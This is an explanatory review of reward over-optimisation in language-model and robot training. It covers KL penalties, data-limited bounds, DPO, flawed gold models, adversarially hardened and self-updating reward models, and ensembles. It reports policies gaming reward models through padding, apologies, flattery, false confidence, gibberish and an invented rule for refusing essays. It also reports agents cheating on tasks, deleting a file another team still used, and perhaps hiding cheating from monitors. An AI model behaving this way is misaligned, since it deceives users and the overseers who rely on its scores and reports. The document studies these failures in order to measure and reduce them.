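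How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. Accuracy started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% without a penalty, compared with 55.5% with one. When a programmed check of the answer replaced the judge, the penalty made almost no difference at this size and lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. (The large benefit in the first case is consistent with early stopping, since accuracy without regularisation had peaked early in similar runs with the smaller model.)

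A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move equally in every direction, whether or not the reward model has data there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that with this penalty, gold reward kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. A method that modelled where the reward model had data let the policy move further safely.

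### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Then

$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of true reward on average. True reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but further optimisation never lowers it. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall they measured must therefore have another cause. The noise may have a different distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or the errors may depend on the response.

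They think distribution shift is mostly responsible. For best-of-n, the shift can only be towards rare responses, because best-of-n selects from responses written by the starting policy, which also wrote the responses in the proxy's training data. In the earlier mug example, true performance also fell without any new kinds of outcome.

### How much improvement can the data support?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026: the bound given earlier, $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$, on the average true gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$. (As before, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $q$ the share of responses relevant to a prompt.)

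The proof has two halves. One limits what a policy can gain by moving a given distance. For any quantity $f$,

$$E_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^f].$$

For any $t > 0$, let $f$ be $t$ times a response's true reward minus the average true reward, with the subtraction done first. The reference policy chooses without any information about the rewards, so the reward it gets is in effect a random draw from a normal distribution, and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives a gain of at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

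The other half limits what a policy can gain from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2qM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the $2qM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2qM)}$. No way of using the comparisons can exceed this bound, including a better method of training the reward model.

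For example, with 10,000 comparisons, a $q$ of 0.01 and a KL limit of 10 nats, the KL limit alone would allow a gain of $4.5\sigma$. But $\log(1 + 2qM)$ is only 5.3, so the data limit the gain to $3.3\sigma$, and going beyond about 5.3 nats can't raise that maximum. Making full use of 10 nats would take about 1.1 million comparisons. With a KL limit of 3 nats, the maximum would be $2.4\sigma$ and more data wouldn't raise it.

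Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

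The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The two are hard to tell apart over this range because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% while $M$ grows 500-fold. The formula still needs testing with human labels and reinforcement learning, because all the labels came from the gold model and the team reweighted or selected existing responses rather than training a policy.

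### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train on preferences without building a reward model first. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this expression into the usual preference loss, where the constant cancels. It then trains the policy directly on that loss, so the policy also serves as its own reward model.

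Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that performance also rises and then falls with direct alignment algorithms. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. Win rates were highest at intermediate KL divergences. When the KL limit was loose, performance often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one.

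The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour either of Gao and colleagues' formulas.

The cause must be partly different here. These methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy never tries out its own responses and can't discover one that scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss, which many different policies can minimise. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy produces equally often. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each response won one. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that produces A and B half the time each minimises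 the loss, but so does one that produces A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98%, even though C was never compared with anything. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

A rise and fall in true performance is therefore not enough to show that a policy has exploited a separate reward model.

### When the gold model is wrong too

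The gold model is also learned, and it makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their prompts. With $n = 10$, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With $n = 30{,}000$, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so a gold-reward curve counts the change as an improvement.

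Such errors dominated in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Their gold model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labelled the training data for smaller judges. When policies were trained against judges that gave a score directly, gold reward rose and then fell, as usual. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. Policies trained against judges that wrote out their reasoning did much better, and their gold rewards were still rising at the end of training.

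The team read over 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it had learned a trick. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, inserted a marker to suggest that its response had ended, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold model gave this the maximum score. Rewriting the gold model's instructions to target the trick did not stop the trick from working. The same policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a higher win rate than several much stronger models.

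The reasoning judges were trained on the gold model's written reasoning, and judges that reasoned without this training produced the usual fall in gold score. The trained judges probably inherited the gold model's weaknesses, so a policy that exploited them also exploited the gold model. A rising gold score is therefore reassuring only if the gold model and the proxy make different mistakes.

### From average reward to false successes

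Much of this should apply to success classifiers, since reward models are also classifiers trained on a limited set of labels. The mug example follows the same rise and fall. With simulated robots, researchers don't need a gold model because the simulator records what really happened. The two formulas can't carry over unchanged, because both eventually fall without limit and a success rate can't go below zero.

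A single average is also less informative for a robot. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, a curve of true success would have hidden the growth in wrong-object failures. Even the failure rate understates the side effect, because some successful attempts also opened the wrong drawer. Including those, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for training on true completion. KL divergence from the starting policy didn't reveal the problem either, because it was about the same for policies trained on Robometer's scores as for those trained on rewards that didn't amplify the failure.

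*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with best-of-n. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short movement sequences at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors picked the one with the highest combined score for progress and safety. The score was hand-written, not learned, but a version of the simulator without those errors supplied the true reward.

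In one task, placing an apple, the proxy reward kept rising as the number of proposals grew from 5 to 50, while the true reward of the chosen movements fell. The only error there was random noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects. This doesn't contradict the argument about noise, because noise in a position isn't independent noise in the score. It can make a near miss look like a success, but it probably changes little when the arm is far from everything. (Khattar and colleagues picked this task to illustrate the effect, and each point averages only ten attempts.)

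Across all 60 combinations of task and difficulty, going from 1 proposal to 75 with the flawed simulator still raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the safety violation rate from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an exact simulator, 75 proposals gave a safe completion rate of 49.8% and a safety violation rate of 4.5%.

Although the average improved, one kind of error became more common. Khattar and colleagues counted the choices that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule in the exact simulator. With noisy positions, the count rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75, even under a rule that rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the count rose from 17 to 50, and when it responded too strongly, the count rose from 16 to 42. A filter based on the simulator's predictions cannot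 catch these choices, because the simulator predicts that they are safe.

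## What do language models exploit in learned reward models, and can the models be hardened?

An average score also doesn't show what a policy does to earn it. Language models trained on learned rewards mostly exaggerate ordinary writing habits, such as padding, stock phrases, flattery and unearned confidence. Deliberate searches for flaws in reward models find much stranger ones, including gibberish that outscores good answers. Developers can harden a reward model against specific kinds of exploit, but protection against one kind often does little against another.

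### Habits that ordinary training exaggerates

Length is the easiest exploit to measure. Raters often mistake length for thoroughness, so a reward model trained on their choices rewards length itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, including *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which found that responses grew steadily longer during training and that length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

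In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with four standard algorithms against a frozen copy of Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model. Responses became 31% to 47% longer for the 3-billion-parameter chat model and 15% to 21% longer for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Longer answers aren't necessarily worse, but comparing a benchmark's scores with and without a correction for length shows roughly how much of a gain came from length. The scores here are win rates, meaning how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. With GRPO, the smaller model's win rate rose from 15.8% to 25.6% without the correction and from 15.5% to 22.7% with it, so by this measure about a quarter of the gain came from length. With REINFORCE++, the algorithm that produced the longest answers, the share was over two-fifths.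 On a separate benchmark graded by GPT-4, none of the four algorithms improved the smaller model's score.

Policies can also exploit stock phrases. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this persistently, and its training collapsed. This is a single case, reported without a count of the apologies, so it is hard to know how typical it is. The reward model plausibly learned this because many preferred responses in the training data apologised before correcting an error or declining a dangerous request, and an apology is easier to recognise than the good judgement behind it.

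Agreement with the user earns reward because raters tend to prefer answers that confirm their own views. Even a slight tendency can matter a lot. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives the agreeing answer a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, this lead multiplies the odds of agreement by

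$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{0.1}\right) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

A policy that agreed in 10% of such cases before training would agree in 87% of them afterwards.

Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback increases this kind of agreement, and that models sometimes agree with a user's false claim despite having learned the correct information. They also cite a test of twelve models in which larger models agreed more, perhaps because they could better infer the user's beliefs. That comparison is weaker evidence about reward models, since finished models differ in many other ways.

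A reward model can favor a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a confident correct answer, 0.7 to a confident and plausible wrong one, and 0.5 to an honest "I don't know". The policy then gets the most reward by always sounding confident, even on questions it is certain to get wrong. Invented reasoning can also earn reward, because a reward model that receives only the text may be unable to distinguish it from a real derivation. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints in the prompt, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the hints proportionally more often.

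These exploits need different fixes. Rewarding the apology was the reward model's own error, since raters presumably never wanted one in every response, and accurate labels on a few hundred such responses might well correct it. But length, agreement and confidence sway the raters as well as the model, so more labels from the same people could make the problem worse.

### Models that judge whether an answer is correct

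For language models, the closest counterpart of a success classifier is a *learned verifier*, a model that judges whether an answer is correct. Developers use one where a rule-based checker would be too rigid, for example by rejecting "one half" when the reference answer is 0.5.

Learned verifiers can accept inputs that no person would. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, summarise two findings from 2025. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* showed that trivial additions to a response can make a language model score it highly regardless of the answer's quality. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-Based Verifiers* found that malformed text can expose similar weaknesses in verifiers used to train models on mathematics.

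A fault like this is especially dangerous in training because the same trick may work on many questions. Suppose a policy can solve 30% of its problems, but a trivial response passes on 60%. The trivial response earns twice as much reward, and the policy can produce it without learning anything about the problems.

A judge that reasons before giving a score may not be safer. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which such judges consistently did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained against them.

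### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues searched for meaningless text that would score highly on two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version, which Huang and colleagues had used for training, had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues ran two searches against each model and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

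| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Average score, random text | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Average score, text found by the two searches | 33.6 and 43.8 | 16.9 and 14.8 |
| Share of found texts that beat the GPT-5 answer | 97.6% and 100% | 97.9% and 92.9% |

For example, one prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.6, while a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.8.

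Random text scored very badly, so these reward models don't overrate all unfamiliar text. They give most nonsense a low score but rare examples an extremely high one, and a spot check could easily miss them. In one of the searches against the Llama-based model, the first seven-eighths of each text still scored below the GPT-5 answers on average, and the score jumped only at full length.

Ordinary training does not seem to find such text. Huang and colleagues' policies trained on the same reward model and ended up with longer answers and higher win rates, which they could hardly have achieved by writing gibberish. Unlike ordinary training, the search had no KL penalty, and its set-up took it outside natural language from the start.

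A KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish, as it does the overrated string that Kwa and colleagues found. If the reference policy has at most a 10% chance of continuing the jumble at each of 2,048 tokens, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least $2048 \times \ln 10$, or about 4,700 nats, from the reference policy. The best gibberish scored about 26 points more than the GPT-5 answers, so even a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.006$ would outweigh that gain.

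The trivial inputs that fool verifiers are much easier to reach. Some are short, so a policy could produce one by chance during training. If the initial policy did so once in 100,000 attempts, a policy that always produced that input would have a KL divergence of 11.5 nats from it. Ordinary training has reached such inputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a training run that collapsed into short, empty responses that the judge wrongly rewarded, and *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-Based Verifiers* also reports policies that exploited a learned verifier during training.

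### Hardening a reward model with damaged text

*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied it to reward models by damaging their training responses automatically. A damaged response should never score higher than the original, so they added a penalty for any pair in which it does:

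$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the damaged version of response $y$, and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2.0, the penalty is $0.25w$ when the damaged version scores 2.5 and zero when it scores 1.5. The training needs no human labels, because the damage determines which version is worse.

One method added typing errors, including repeated or missing words. Another made token swaps chosen to raise the score, and a third inserted unrelated sentences into the response. A fourth left the words unchanged but slightly shifted the numerical vectors that represent them inside the model. A fifth trained the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

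To test the results, Tamber and colleagues edited each rejected response for up to 512 rounds, or until it outscored the preferred response to the same prompt. Separately, they inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses and counted how often the score rose. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each reward model. None of the training methods used the natural-sounding word swaps in the fourth column.

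| Added training | Typing errors | Score-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.79% |
| Score-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Shifted vectors | 89% | 93% | 98% | 1.99% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

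Hardening a model against one kind of damage partly protects it against similar kinds. Training on score-guided swaps also helped against typing errors, but training on either did little against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the weakness to them and helped somewhat with the other kinds of damage. In rerankers, which are models that sort search results, however, training on inserted sentences made typing errors and token swaps slightly more successful.

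The natural-sounding swaps are probably the most relevant to a policy that writes fluent text, and they still worked 97% of the time against the best reward model. Hardening did make them more laborious, as the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83. (The high success rates partly reflect the generous limit of 512 rounds.)

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies on the hardened reward models. They used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. Policies trained on hardened reward models won about 46% of comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary one and lost between 39% and 43%, with the rest tied. They led by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the KL penalty and the strength of the hardening. For comparison, the policies trained on the ordinary reward model led the untrained model by 12 to 16 points.

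The improvement is modest and doesn't seem to come from better accuracy. The most strongly hardened reward model fitted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, yet the policies trained against it still won. Repeated training runs would make the result more convincing, since the significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

Policies trained on hardened reward models also tended to drift less from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence per token, and they drifted least with the strongest hardening. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign of less reward hacking. But a policy also drifts less if its reward is harder to raise. They did not count false successes directly.

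They also did not test length, apologies or agreement. The inserted sentences most resemble padding, but they raised the score only 2.33% of the time even before hardening, so reward models that favour long answers presumably do so because the extra text looks relevant. The penalty is hard to extend to such cases. Misspelling words always makes an answer worse, but making it longer or more agreeable sometimes improves it, so someone has to judge each case.

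*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to the conditions of ordinary training. According to Tamber et al. and Zhang et al., it trains a second policy to write poor responses that score highly, then uses them as negative examples for the reward model. The method identifies these responses by disagreement between several reward models, so it could miss an error that they all share.

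### Updating the reward model during training

Robot researchers have retrained success classifiers on the policy's own behaviour, labelled as failure. Huang and colleagues' method for language models, R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model), also updates the reward model throughout training, but it takes its labels from the reward model itself. Each training step adds three operations:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them using both the text and the policy's *hidden states*, the internal vectors that the policy computes while processing the text.
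2. After the policy's update, the system takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and labels them as better and worse.
3. The reward model trains on these pairs. Most of it stays frozen, and only the final scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states change. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which otherwise shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

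The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with GRPO. Both win rates come from the benchmark described earlier.

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length | Length (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 22.9% | 100 |
| Frozen | 32.6% | 29.5% | 117 |
| Trained further beforehand on labelled preferences | 34.3% | 31.5% | 120 |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 33.9% | 32.0% | 118 |
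| R2M | 39.4% | 35.6% | 106 |

R2M gave the highest win rates and the shortest answers of any trained policy. On a summarising task, its win rate was 81.0%, compared with 75.2% with a frozen reward model and 67.0% with updates to only the scoring layer. The hidden states matter, since when Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise in a similar experiment, the length-corrected win rate fell from 34.5% to 25.4%.

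Training the reward model on its own labels raised its accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3% to 78.6%, which is surprising because those labels contain no outside information about which response is better. This may be because the best and worst of eight responses usually differ enough for the reward model to rank them correctly, so most of the labels are right and training on them smooths out scattered errors.

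That explanation wouldn't cover a systematic error. If the reward model overrates apologies, the most apologetic response may get the highest score, and the update will then label it as the better one. Hidden states might help separate exploitative responses from normal ones. In a small sample that Huang and colleagues sorted by hand, the average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. But R2M gets no information that one of these groups is bad. Huang and colleagues measured win rates, accuracy and length, so it is unknown whether R2M would have prevented the apologies.

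Their theoretical argument doesn't settle this either. They prove that the reward model's average error is at most

$$\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C + L\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distribution shift, $C$ and $L$ are constants, and $\gamma$ measures how closely the hidden-state features match those of an ideal response. For a frozen reward model, the limit is $C + L\Delta$. R2M therefore lowers the first term, but a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. The term for distribution shift, which R2M is meant to address, is the same in both.

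R2M's policies moved further from the reference policy than those trained on the frozen reward model. Huang and colleagues see this as a benefit, while Tamber and colleagues prefer less movement. Both methods produced better policies, so how far a policy moves from the reference policy is a poor measure of reward hacking.

Fresh human labels avoid the circularity. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the last. People would still have to notice the exploit, and constant apologies are easier to notice than subtle flattery.

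### How often do current models game their scoring?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test measures the tendency of finished models to game their scoring. Because these models have been through many kinds of training, the rates can't show how often a policy trained on one learned classifier would exploit that classifier.

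The test covers 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan. The rates for the Claude models come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the rates for Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

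| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The definition of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is broad and includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

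The rates also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, a similar test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was Claude Opus 5.5's 11%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that training may also inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating from monitors, in which case some measured rates could be too low.

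Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent had 50 independent chances a day and took 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

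## Do ensembles of reward models prevent exploitation?

Ensembles usually reduce exploitation, but they can't stop a policy from exploiting a mistake that every member makes. They can help without anyone knowing in advance what the mistake is, whereas hardening a reward model requires someone to choose the kind of damage to train on.

Five reward models trained from different random starting points should give similar scores to familiar inputs but different scores to unfamiliar ones, where training barely constrains them. If a policy finds an output that one model overrates, the other four would probably score it lower, so the policy would gain little.

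### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The third rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance, so it lowers the reward wherever the models disagree.

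As an example with invented numbers, suppose five success classifiers judge the mug task and their log-odds are the scores. One classifier greatly overrates a blocked camera view, and all five overrate the tilted mug.

| Outcome | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Blocked view | 15.0, −1.2, −0.8, −1.1, −0.9 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −18.3 |
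| Tilted mug | 2.5, 2.7, 2.3, 2.6, 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.49 |

The mean ranks the blocked view above a real success, because a single extreme score can outweigh four sensible ones. The other two rules catch it. (Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds would also catch it, since one classifier could then add at most 0.2 to the mean. The blocked view would get 0.42 and the real success 0.88.)

All of the rules fail on the tilted mug. Each classifier scores it 0.5 higher than a real success, and its scores are no more spread out, so every rule also scores it exactly 0.5 higher, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

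Taking the minimum can also fail, because one classifier's error can override four correct scores. If one classifier gave the correctly placed mug −1.5, the minimum would rank the mug below the blocked view.

Taking the minimum also makes sense only if the models' scores share a scale. Only the differences between a preference model's scores are meaningful, so one model's scores could all be lower than the others' for arbitrary reasons. To address this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. Success probabilities don't have this problem because they already share a scale.

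### The case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Their ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, all with the same pretraining and trained on the same comparisons. The five differed only in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

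The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. All three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% in final gold score with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

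PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. With a KL penalty weight of 0.01, both prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy then improved much less.

The disagreement between the five models suggests why this worked. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. So averaging alone let the policy drift towards responses that only some of the models overrated, and the penalty mostly prevented that drift.

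Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Ensembles also helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

However, this design leaves out errors that all the reward models share, which ensembles are least able to fix. If the gold model overrates long answers, all five reward models learn to do the same, and the longer answers then register as an improvement in the gold score. The random label flips don't add a shared error either.

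### Does different pretraining help?

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

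The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but often chose different responses. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't.

Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same summaries. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. By this measure, models with the same pretraining corrected less than half as much of the overrating as models with different pretraining did (0.25 versus 0.53).

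The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary summary from the same policy, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble averages the scores of its five reward models.

| Parameters per model | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

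Ensembles whose members were pretrained differently had the larger gain at every model size. But a single 3-billion-parameter model did as well as an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, which has more parameters in total. On a chat task, the ensemble was slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%. For a fixed budget, one larger reward model may be about as good as an ensemble.

The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels. At the largest size, with reward models that had been pretrained differently, taking the minimum score won 88.3% of comparisons and taking the mean won 90.0%.

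In reinforcement learning, the benefit of different pretraining depended on the size of the reward models. With 770-million-parameter reward models on the summarising task, reducing the KL penalty weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score the larger model gave the policy from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for an ensemble with shared pretraining. It raised the score from 1.85 to 2.04 for an ensemble with different pretraining. The same reduction lowered all three scores with the smallest reward models and raised them with the largest. At the largest size, the two kinds of ensemble ended with equal scores when they averaged their members' rewards.

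These scores may be too high, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Evaluation with a separate language model that was never trained on those data showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up during reinforcement learning. They trained policies on the ensemble with different pretraining and on each of its members, and found five habits that the ensemble did not prevent:

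- On the chat task, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% were lists, and raters had preferred them about as often as they had rejected them.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that summaries copied from the source also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became very short.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is harder to contradict.

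Reward models trained on the same data can learn the same error. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries, so every model could learn to reward length. Suppose each of the five models adds between 0.09 and 0.11 points for every ten extra words. For a summary 200 words longer than any in the data, the extra words add 1.8 to 2.2 points. The models nearly agree even though they are extrapolating far outside their data, so even taking the minimum leaves a bonus of 1.8 points.

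Shared pretraining can also produce shared errors. Fine-tuning mostly builds on features the network already has. If those features barely distinguish a tilted mug from a properly placed one, every reward model built on that network will have trouble distinguishing them. Different pretraining seeds give somewhat different features, but Eisenstein and colleagues' five models still had the same architecture and were trained on the same text.

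Disagreement can also be low on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Predictions on such inputs often drift towards a constant, so five classifiers trained on the same photographs may all give about the same score.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error reduces the value of an ensemble. If $J$ models have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

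$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models never raises this above 2. At a correlation of 0.8, five models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

The correlation also affects how much selection an ensemble can withstand. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the mean score picks the best of $K$ responses, the expected loss in quality, compared with picking the truly best one, is at most

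$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{J_{\text{eff}}}},$$

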